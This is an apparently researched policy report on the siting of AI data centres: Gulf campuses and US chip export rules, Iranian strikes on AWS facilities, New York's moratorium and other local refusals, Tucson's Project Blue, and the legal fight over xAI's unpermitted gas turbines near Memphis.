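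None of these accounts identifies a project that American regulators refused and a developer then built in the Gulf. Transformer gave two examples of refusals: regulators vetoed an Amazon deal to buy more power from a nuclear plant, and Meta reportedly abandoned a site because of a rare bee. It linked neither to a project abroad, and Meta's largest American data centre is in Louisiana. Transformer also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed building in the UAE but turned to American sites after officials in Washington raised concerns about building abroad.

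American companies are spending far more at home than in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated this spending at about $670 billion for 2026, and Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure this year, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion over several years. The UAE has promised to match its investment there with investment in American AI infrastructure. If it keeps that promise, the deal will add capacity in both countries.

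The United States probably has at least half of the world's AI computing. Richardson and colleagues' 2024 figure for the US share of all computing capacity was 54 percent, and the Middle East Institute says the country buys about as much cloud computing as the rest of the world combined. Neither figure is for AI chips alone, so the true share could be well above half. Before the war, the institute projected that the six Gulf monarchies could take 5 to 10 percent of new AI processors over the next decade.

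The American approval process explains little of the capacity in Abu Dhabi, most of which would probably have gone there anyway. Slow grid connections at home may have made American firms more willing to accept the invitation to build there.

### Licences for the chips

American export control gave these projects more trouble than any other approval. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's January 2025 worldwide chip rule just before the President visited the Gulf, but older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Microsoft had already met this problem in September 2024, when it was still waiting for licences to ship some components for its work with G42, according to a Financial Times report that Transformer cites.

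The first large approvals came in November 2025, six months after the agreements. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

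Just Security reports several causes for the delay. The Commerce Department wanted the UAE to act on its investment pledges first, the State Department had concerns about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati links to China. The approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that these ties may have helped the UAE, but doesn't show that they did.

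The delay probably didn't slow the Abu Dhabi campus much, because the buildings for its first chips were finished only in December 2026. It may have mattered more to investors, who had to commit billions without knowing whether the chips would arrive.

The Commerce Department publicly described the licence conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The licences also limited remote access from China, according to Just Security. Licence files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often American officials could enter the buildings or what records they could demand.

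David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought that checking for smuggling would be easy because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the server racks. Patel and colleagues agree that such visits are necessary, since anyone with physical access to a chip can make its location software report a false position. Counting racks shows that the chips are still there, but not who is using them. To find that out, an operator has to check its customers, and a determined customer can hide behind a shell company. Patel and colleagues cite TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips for orders placed by another firm.

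In July 2026 the United States gave up much of this control. Under a rule set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers can now receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

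Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join it. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the April deadline, they will have to apply again. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave the UAE's support for American military operations as one reason for the change.

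Just Security objected that this lifted the security conditions on earlier shipments, along with the limits on Chinese customers. A second rule has since restored some of these restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

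The July rule still restricts how approved buyers use chips. The November requirement is one of those restrictions, so it appears to cover G42 as well, but it does not bring back the site-by-site security terms. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but for approved buyers the US government now relies much more on the companies to know their customers and on the Emirati authorities to cooperate.

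### Four risks of building abroad

In August 2026, Brookings set out four risks in the first of a series of papers on frontier AI data centres overseas. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the companies on the July list.

Thieves could target both the chips and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training can cost billions of dollars, but the weights fit into a few terabytes, so a thief who gets into the system can copy them. Pilz told Transformer that China could steal models more easily from sites abroad, where American agencies have less ability to investigate. Patel and colleagues think the danger of chips reaching China is exaggerated, because American companies will run most of the Gulf's computing. That argument extends to model weights only if American operators keep the same protections abroad as at home. They would need secure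 storage, limits on how fast data can leave the building, and background checks on staff.

A host government can also use its own law to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. In response, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government or firm keep its data in the Gulf under its home country's law. CSIS presents them partly as a way around burdensome regulation. A company would have to trust the host to respect the arrangement in a serious dispute.

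Dependency would take longer to develop. If American firms came to rely on computing in the Gulf, the host states could use that reliance as leverage in a diplomatic quarrel, and replacing the sites would take years. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that AI data centres will ever be so concentrated. American firms could do without the Abu Dhabi campus today, with 200 megawatts finished, but would find it much harder to give up if it reached 5 gigawatts.

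Brookings treats physical attack separately because no agreement with a host country can rule it out. It does not conclude that any of the four risks makes building abroad unacceptable. How serious the risks are depends on who runs the site, what work it does and how closely the host is aligned with the United States. Less is at risk at a site that answers customers' questions with an older model than at one that trains a new model.

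### The Iranian strikes

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Latitude Media calls this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. The drones cut power to the buildings, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Banks, payment services and consumer apps across the region went offline. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence operations.

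In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran claimed missile strikes on two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage there.

In September, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or one of its three zones in the UAE, and customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers who had stored data only in the damaged facilities lost it permanently. The attacks hit ordinary cloud sites built before the 2025 agreements, but an AI campus depends just as much on transformers and cooling equipment that a drone can destroy.

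Many investors carried on. A week after the March strikes, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Humain was trying to raise $2.5 billion in September, and Amazon itself promised its 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia after the attacks. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand, though as a developer it has an interest in saying so. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. He said some international investors were continuing almost as before, while others, whom he didn't name, were waiting to see what happens.

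The financial case for building in the Gulf is now weaker. Just Security's researchers assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The delay alone would put the UAE four months behind the United States instead of two months ahead. Insurance on a $30 billion project would cost $150 million a year, nearly a third of the project's savings on electricity. A company that sells blast-proof panels estimates that protecting a site adds another 5 to 7 percent to the site's cost.

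In July, the United States eased its export rules, which gave the Gulf projects support when they needed it. That support doesn't protect the data centres from missiles, and it may not last, because President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build abroad.

### What outsiders can learn about the sites

The public did not know exactly where the Abu Dhabi campus was until Iran published a map of it. Two people familiar with the project then confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In the United States, neighbours and reporters would normally have learned the location from a rezoning application or an air permit, even if the developer had hidden its own name. Gulf residents also have little chance to oppose a project once they know about it. CSIS notes that political dissent in Gulf states can bring severe punishment.

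Outsiders follow construction mainly through company announcements and satellite images. They know more about who may use the chips, because the American rule names the approved buyers. That is more than an American planning file usually includes, but the list does not show how many chips each company has installed or what it runs on them.

The war may make the later phases harder to monitor. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was quietly redesigning the project after the attacks. The first gigawatt would go ahead with extra protection, while the other four would probably be spread over several sites, some underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the redesign goes ahead, analysts who now track one large site by satellite will have to find several smaller ones, and will see little of any built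 underground.

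## New York's moratorium and local refusals in the United States

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause approvals for large data centres. Many towns and counties had already adopted their own pauses or bans. If strict approval drives American computing abroad, some of the projects refused in these places should have moved to other countries. Developers have sued over some refusals, redesigned some projects and dropped others, but no project that left the country appears in the main accounts of local opposition.

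### Executive Order 62

Governor Kathy Hochul has ordered the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to set aside applications to build or expand any data centre that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. According to *New York State E.O. 62*, ISOC LIVE's summary of the order, buildings on the same or adjoining sites count as one data centre. A developer therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, but could still build two 45-megawatt sites a few miles apart. In *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Davis Polk suggests that they consider shrinking projects to below 50 megawatts.

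The order pauses only discretionary permits, which officials use their judgement to approve or refuse. DEC can still grant registrations, coverage under existing general permits for water discharges, and other approvals that are automatic once a project meets fixed conditions. It can also finish processing any application it had declared complete before 14 July. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Even so, a campus of more than 50 megawatts will probably need a discretionary air permit for its backup generators, so the order is likely to stop most of the projects it covers.

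The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a generic environmental impact statement. This is a single study of how data centres affect electricity demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities across the state. The department must hold a public hearing and take written comments before it finishes. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state can't carry out its usual environmental reviews of individual data centres during the study.

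The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The governor's press release also ties the end of the pause to new regulatory standards, whereas the order ties it to the study. Developers therefore have no firm date to plan around, and a later governor could withdraw the order or keep it in place.

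The order also requires the Department of Public Service to consider a fund into which data centres would pay in advance for grid improvements, with an insurance pool to cover projects that never open. It gives DEC a year to report on whether its water rules capture data centres' water use. In September Hochul announced further transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). If the state carries all this out, outsiders will be able to learn more about a New York data centre after the pause than before it.

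### The legislature's 20-megawatt bill

The order is separate from the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which New York's legislature passed on 4 June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would pause state permits for data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, so it would cover smaller projects than the order does, but its pause would end after one year. It would also require the state's utility regulator to create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres.

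Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on 2 December that the bill was still making its way to Governor Hochul's desk. On the same day, more than 100 community leaders and environmentalists urged her to sign it, according to a campaign group's press release carried by Targeted News Service. Until she signs it, the state's pause does not apply to data centres between 20 and 50 megawatts.

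The bill's opponents were mainly worried about jobs and investment. Ken Pokalsky of the state's Business Council called its mandates "expansive and unworkable", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, who leads an association of pipe-trades unions, objected only to the 12-month freeze, because his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centres. President Trump has criticised Hochul's order as harmful to the national economy.

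### What New York had to lose

By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, more than 8 gigawatts of it in 2025. The requested capacity is over ten times what is operating in Johor, but some of these projects would never have opened, whatever the approval policy. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the American market has far too many early-stage projects, many of them speculative plans by inexperienced developers.

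Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion. At the building costs in Qu and colleagues' model, which exclude chips, that would pay for about 0.6 to 1 gigawatt, or 5 to 9 percent of the queue. If the $10 billion includes chips, the capacity is smaller. The order has therefore probably held up closer to one gigawatt than to twelve.

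New York also had few large data centres, one of which is Core42's 70-megawatt campus. The order lets existing sites keep running, so unlike China's ban on Bitcoin mining, it gives operators no reason to move machines. The state may instead lose growth that was only beginning. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who supports the bill, said New York was becoming a major target because of its cool climate, fresh water, available land and existing energy infrastructure, according to Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium*.

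Five months is too short to see where that growth will go. Developers who want to stay in the north-east can look to neighbouring states. Texas, usually the easiest large state to build in, became a less certain option on 3 August, when it announced its own pause pending a state audit. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that same month that governors and state lawmakers elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York's example.

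### Maine's veto

Maine nearly imposed a moratorium before New York did. In the spring of 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 megawatts while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because lawmakers had refused to exempt one project, the planned redevelopment of a former paper mill in Jay.

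In her veto message, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). But she objected that the bill blocked a project with "strong local support from its host community and region". Maine then abolished its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch).

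A uniform statewide limit applies equally to towns that want a data centre and towns that don't. Losing a project would have mattered to Jay even if the developer had built the same capacity in New Hampshire. Maine's later decision to end the tax incentives may still discourage developers because it raises the cost of every project, but they can still choose to build.

### Why residents object

The most widely shared complaint is about electricity bills. A utility that expects a large data centre builds lines and substations for it, and regulators usually let the utility recover the cost from its customers. If a utility spends $500 million on equipment for a campus that never opens, and a million households have to cover the cost, each pays $500. New York's order identifies this risk, and the proposed insurance pool is meant to deal with it. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026),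 made the same point about improvements to the grid: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

Data centres are only one cause of higher electricity prices, and a data centre that pays for its own connection and uses it steadily can help spread the grid's fixed costs. The complaint that data centres raise household bills is strongest where a utility has to build a lot of new equipment based on a developer's forecast. There, making the developer pay in advance protects households more directly than a moratorium does.

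Water and noise are more local concerns. New York's order warns that large withdrawals could strain aquifers, rivers and public waterworks. State Senator Liz Krueger, another supporter of the bill, complained of noise that gives people headaches for miles around. In Lysander, a town near Syracuse, more than 350 people came to a board meeting in May to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt data centre on 120 acres, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, which was due to expire in November unless extended, but the state's order now also holds up projects of that size.

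Residents also resent learning about a project late. The short notice that Miklian found helps explain why people ask for a moratorium, which may be their only way to get time to study a proposal that officials have been negotiating for months. Voters supported tighter controls in 46 of the 47 US local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

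A Brookings article accepts many of these concerns but argues that a moratorium can't replace oversight. Slower construction won't end the demand for computing, and communities that allow data centres will still need safeguards, especially if some residents never wanted the centres. The article warns that badly drafted long-term bans could hurt the digital economy. Its case is more persuasive against permanent bans than against pauses like New York's, which give officials time to write the rules that Brookings wants, although residents would be no better protected than before if a pause ended without new rules.

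A refusal may also protect residents from only some of the harms. If a developer moves a campus to the next county, the people who objected avoid its noise and exhaust, but the campus can still raise their bills if both counties share a utility. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, uses this point to argue for federal action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Most decisions remain local for now, and the federal permitting law of December 2026 does little to change that.

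### Counting the refusals

Published counts of local moratoria range from 76 to about 600, largely because they cover different things. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban, three of them permanent. The league did not claim its list was complete. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted every town, city and county that had passed a moratorium or ban by October. AGC's count of 603 also includes other kinds of restriction.

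The Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society lab, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia, has the most useful count of moratoriums because it reviews each one and includes only those still in force. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that the lab had found more than 300 in 45 states by early November. Local governments adopted 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The number fell to 28 in September. The most common length is one year, though councils often can and do extend them. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted in November to keep its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

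A moratorium in force may not be stopping anything, so the number of affected projects matters more.

| What the source counts | Period | Projects | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled after local opposition | 2024 | 6 | no figure | Gizmodo |
| Cancelled after local opposition | 2025 | 25 | at least 4.7 GW | Gizmodo |
| Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
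| Blocked or delayed by local opposition | January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Likely to be delayed by a moratorium | October 2026 | 3 | about 2.3 GW | Tom's Hardware |

The cancellation figures come from the data service Heatmap Pro, as reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The next two rows come from Data Center Watch, a project of the risk-analysis firm 10a Labs, and the 2026 figures appear in the project's *Q1 2026*. Data Center Watch adds delayed projects to blocked ones, so a campus delayed three months by an extra hearing counts the same as one blocked by a council. Its totals therefore measure lost capacity poorly, though they are a good measure of how widespread opposition has become.

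The last row comes from a SemiAnalysis audit reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with a moratorium, about 21 gigawatts in total, and found that 2.3 gigawatts, or 11 percent, were likely to be delayed. For comparison, it expects 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027. Most moratoria were unlikely to delay a project because they did not cover its site, did not stop a permit it still needed, or would end before they could affect its schedule.

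This is the best available estimate of what moratoria stop, but it is probably somewhat low. It leaves out the Texas pause, and an audit of existing projects cannot count those that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that local governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has applied, so the second omission will matter more over time. Such a moratorium delays no current project, but it may lead a developer to leave the town out when it next considers sites.

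Cancellations have also become more common. Fortune reported in May that opponents had stopped more than 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total since the start of 2025 to more than 45. Other trackers count fewer. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February and found that most others were delayed.

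### What developers do after a refusal

Some developers fight to keep their original site. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms have started to respond to local opposition with lawsuits, and that some are winning. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre now priced at $16 billion. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began soon afterwards. A small town may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions at stake, so its refusal may not stop the project.

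The AI Now Institute says that some developers respond to moratoria by targeting adjacent areas, and S&P Global quotes a warning that broad moratoria can push projects towards places with more predictable rules. Developers have many such places to choose from, since only about 14 percent of US counties had restrictions in AGC's October count. Few counties have both a strong grid connection and hundreds of acres for sale, but a developer still has far more options than a firm turned away from Singapore or Dublin.

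Nobody has published a count of the refused projects that moved to another county or state. The trackers record what happened to a proposal at its original address, so a developer who withdraws in one county and applies in another under a new company name appears as one cancellation and one new project. The more than 45 cancellations are therefore an upper limit on how many of those projects ended for good. An unknown share continued elsewhere in the United States.

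### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue, a large data centre campus planned outside Tucson, Arizona, continued at the same site despite a refusal. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, chose 290 acres of county land near the Pima County fairgrounds. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land. County officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and residents learned only from a local news site, Arizona Luminaria, that the intended user was Amazon Web Services.

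The land lay outside the city limits. Beale wanted Tucson to annex it so that the city's water utility could supply the campus, at first with drinking water and later with treated wastewater through a new pipeline. The campus's water use became the main objection in the desert city, which depends partly on the shrinking Colorado River. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the project.

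The vote ended the annexation and the city's offer of water, but left the land sale and the county's rezoning in place. Within weeks, Beale proposed a new design for the same site. The computers would be cooled with air and a closed loop of liquid that is filled once, so the project no longer needed a large water supply. Tucson Electric Power remained the electricity supplier, and in December 2025 Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract to provide the campus with 286 megawatts.

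| | Before the council's vote | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 290 acres near the fairgrounds, to be annexed by Tucson | the same land, outside the city |
| Electricity | Tucson Electric Power | Tucson Electric Power |
| Cooling | city water, mostly treated wastewater | air and a sealed liquid loop |
| Main public bodies involved | county, city and state utility regulator | county and state utility regulator |

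The residents who worried about water got much of what they wanted. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, especially in a desert summer, so some of the burden may have shifted from the water supply to the grid. Tucson also lost its influence over the campus. If the city had annexed the site, the council could have set and enforced conditions on water, noise and disclosure through an agreement. Instead, the developer answered to the county and to state regulators, whose hearings on an electricity contract are harder for most residents to follow than a city council meeting.

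The refusal delayed Beale by about four months, from the council's vote to the approval of the electricity contract, though some of that time would have passed anyway. No computing left the county. Tucson's strict decision somewhat weakened public oversight, because the city gave up its say in the project, but it also led to a design that uses far less water.

### The forecast for Latin America

Barnes predicted that data centres refused in the United States would go to Latin America, where they would meet less resistance. None of the trackers or news reports on local opposition identifies a project that moved there. A large move would be hard to miss, because moving a tenth of the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 to a single site abroad would have required a campus about the size of DayOne's in Johor. Smaller moves could go unnoticed, as they could after the refusals in Dublin.

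American companies are interested in the region. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, announced plans for a campus of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia. They presented it as an expansion, not a substitute for a project an American town had rejected. Local customers, cheap renewable power and government invitations can explain such plans without any refusals at home, as they explain much of the building in the Gulf.

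Latin American authorities also approve data centres less readily than the forecast assumes. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's approval for a data centre in Santiago because of concerns about water during a long drought. Google dropped the design and said it would apply again with air cooling, much as Beale did in Arizona a year later.

The forecast could still come true if developers found it much harder to avoid refusals within the United States. Most counties are open and only a small part of planned capacity is delayed, so a developer who loses one site can usually find another under the same federal law, close to the same customers and without an export licence. Simultaneous statewide pauses in several of the largest markets would reduce developers' options far more than another hundred moratoria in towns where nobody has proposed to build.

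## xAI's rapid construction in Memphis

Two years before New York's pause, officials in Memphis, Tennessee, welcomed one of the fastest large data centre projects so far, built by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and maker of the Grok chatbot. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned xAI since February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. The computing stayed in the United States, but xAI built faster than regulators could issue the permits from which outsiders usually learn about a project.

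### From an old factory to a gigawatt

xAI has two main data centres in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work on the first to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. By early September the building had 100,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing for the second, next to an existing building near the Mississippi border, to late February 2025.

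Epoch AI estimates each site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers without counting cooling:

| Date | Colossus 1 (MW) | Colossus 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | work starts | |
| August 2024 | 35 | |
| September 2024 | 139 | |
| February 2025 | 278 | land clearing starts |
| July 2025 | 340 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 268 | 239 |
| April 2026 | 340 | 490 |
| June 2026 | 340 | 946 |

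Colossus 1 lost some capacity in late 2025 while xAI was changing its cooling equipment. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 now have about 1.3 gigawatts combined, more than the operating capacity that Cushman & Wakefield counts in all of Johor. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in November, second only to an Amazon site that Anthropic uses.

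The campus is also spreading into Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In late October Musk announced that two more sites would open, Gun Range by the end of November and Spam in December, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction across all its locations by early November.

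### The steps that saved time

xAI started with buildings that already existed. Besides the Electrolux factory, it bought a Memphis warehouse of nearly a million square feet for Colossus 2, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It later added a second warehouse and a former Duke Energy power plant site, both in Southaven. The energy data firm Cleanview notes that the power plant site still had high-voltage lines. Reusing industrial property probably also reduced the amount of zoning work.

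The company also brought its own power. The first mobile generators reached Colossus 1 four months before it started up, according to Cleanview. In May 2025 the city's utility was supplying the site with 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for another 150. The computers could by then draw 278 megawatts, so nearly half of their power at full load had to come from sources other than the grid.

xAI's third step was to run gas turbines before getting air permits, first in Memphis and then in Southaven. The Decoder reports that xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line to avoid local resistance in Memphis, and Epoch AI suggests that the company may have wanted faster approval. But the site once held a power plant and has transmission lines, which makes it an obvious place for turbines, so xAI might have chosen it anyway.

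Resistance in Memphis may have caused the power plant to move a few miles, but the computers stayed where they were. Memphis residents still live close enough to breathe some of the exhaust, but Mississippi officials now decide on the permits. Tucson's council lost influence over Project Blue in much the same way.

### Whether the turbines needed permits

Southaven's county officially meets federal air standards. In such areas, the Clean Air Act treats a power plant as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. A major source needs a permit before construction. The applicant must model the effect on local air and use the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. Mississippi also requires construction permits for smaller stationary sources. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, set out these rules in the *Complaint* (2026) that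 began its lawsuit against xAI in April.

Mississippi exempts mobile sources, such as vehicles, from permits, but its list of exemptions does not include temporary ones. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator nevertheless told xAI that its turbines would not need a permit. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

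The NAACP replies that federal standards treat a turbine as stationary unless it propels itself, or is meant to be propelled, while it is running, so mounting one on a trailer makes no difference. xAI also laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed at least ten transformers, which suggests it expected to generate power there for a long time.

Officials in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, had earlier accepted a similar argument for Colossus 1. They treated the turbines as "nonroad engines", a category that includes portable machinery and is exempt from construction permits. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county granted a permit for 15 of them. Opponents appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to uphold the permit because it considered the dispute moot.

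The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the nonroad argument in a final rule in January 2026. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed turbines without permits still running in Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of two legal groups representing the NAACP.

Mississippi gave xAI a permit for a separate set of 41 turbines. The NAACP and two other groups appealed against that permit on 9 April, five days before the NAACP sued over the turbines that had no permit (NAACP, 2026). In May the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to stop xAI from using the unpermitted turbines while the case continued, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), a legal group involved in the case.

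In June the Justice Department took xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official testified that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The government could make this argument only because Colossus 2 was already running, since the military can't depend on a data centre that is still waiting for a permit.

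Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case in October but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court, as Stan reports. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

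The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Her ruling removes the company's main defence. But she accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, which may help the company when she considers penalties.

### Counting turbines and estimating emissions

The number of turbines in Southaven grew much faster than the public could follow.

| Date | Turbines on site | Evidence | Source |
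|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | emails from xAI's consultants to the state | NAACP |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | aerial photographs | NAACP |
| January 2026 | at least 27 | aerial photographs | NAACP |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | state regulator and its emails | Gizmodo |
| July 2026 | 69 | state regulator's count | Gaffney |

The lawsuit was therefore out of date within weeks. It describes 27 turbines with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity, but the plant had about 1,775 megawatts by July, according to Gaffney. In mid-July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an intermediate count from regulators' emails.

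The counts at Colossus 1 had differed in the same way. Opponents who flew over that site in spring 2025 photographed 35 turbines, and their thermal images showed that 33 were hot. xAI had applied for a permit covering 15.

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. These gases help form smog. The plaintiffs also estimate 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. If the later figures cover all 1,775 megawatts, both estimates come to about three tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt.

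Both are estimates of what the turbines could emit, which is the legal test for a permit. Actual emissions were probably lower. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running, though it captures only one moment.

xAI's side of the argument is mostly about equipment. Its consultants told the state in November 2025 that the smaller turbines had catalytic systems to remove nitrogen oxides and that most of the larger ones used water injection, which usually removes less. The NAACP agrees that only the smaller model has the catalytic systems. By its figures, that model provides 182 of the 495 megawatts, so 63 percent of the capacity lacked the stronger controls.

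Few measurements of the air itself exist. The city of Memphis had contractors test the air near Colossus 1 in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of pollution. But the tests covered only two days and left out ozone, which already exceeds the federal standard at monitors in the area. The tests also took place before the turbines arrived in Southaven.

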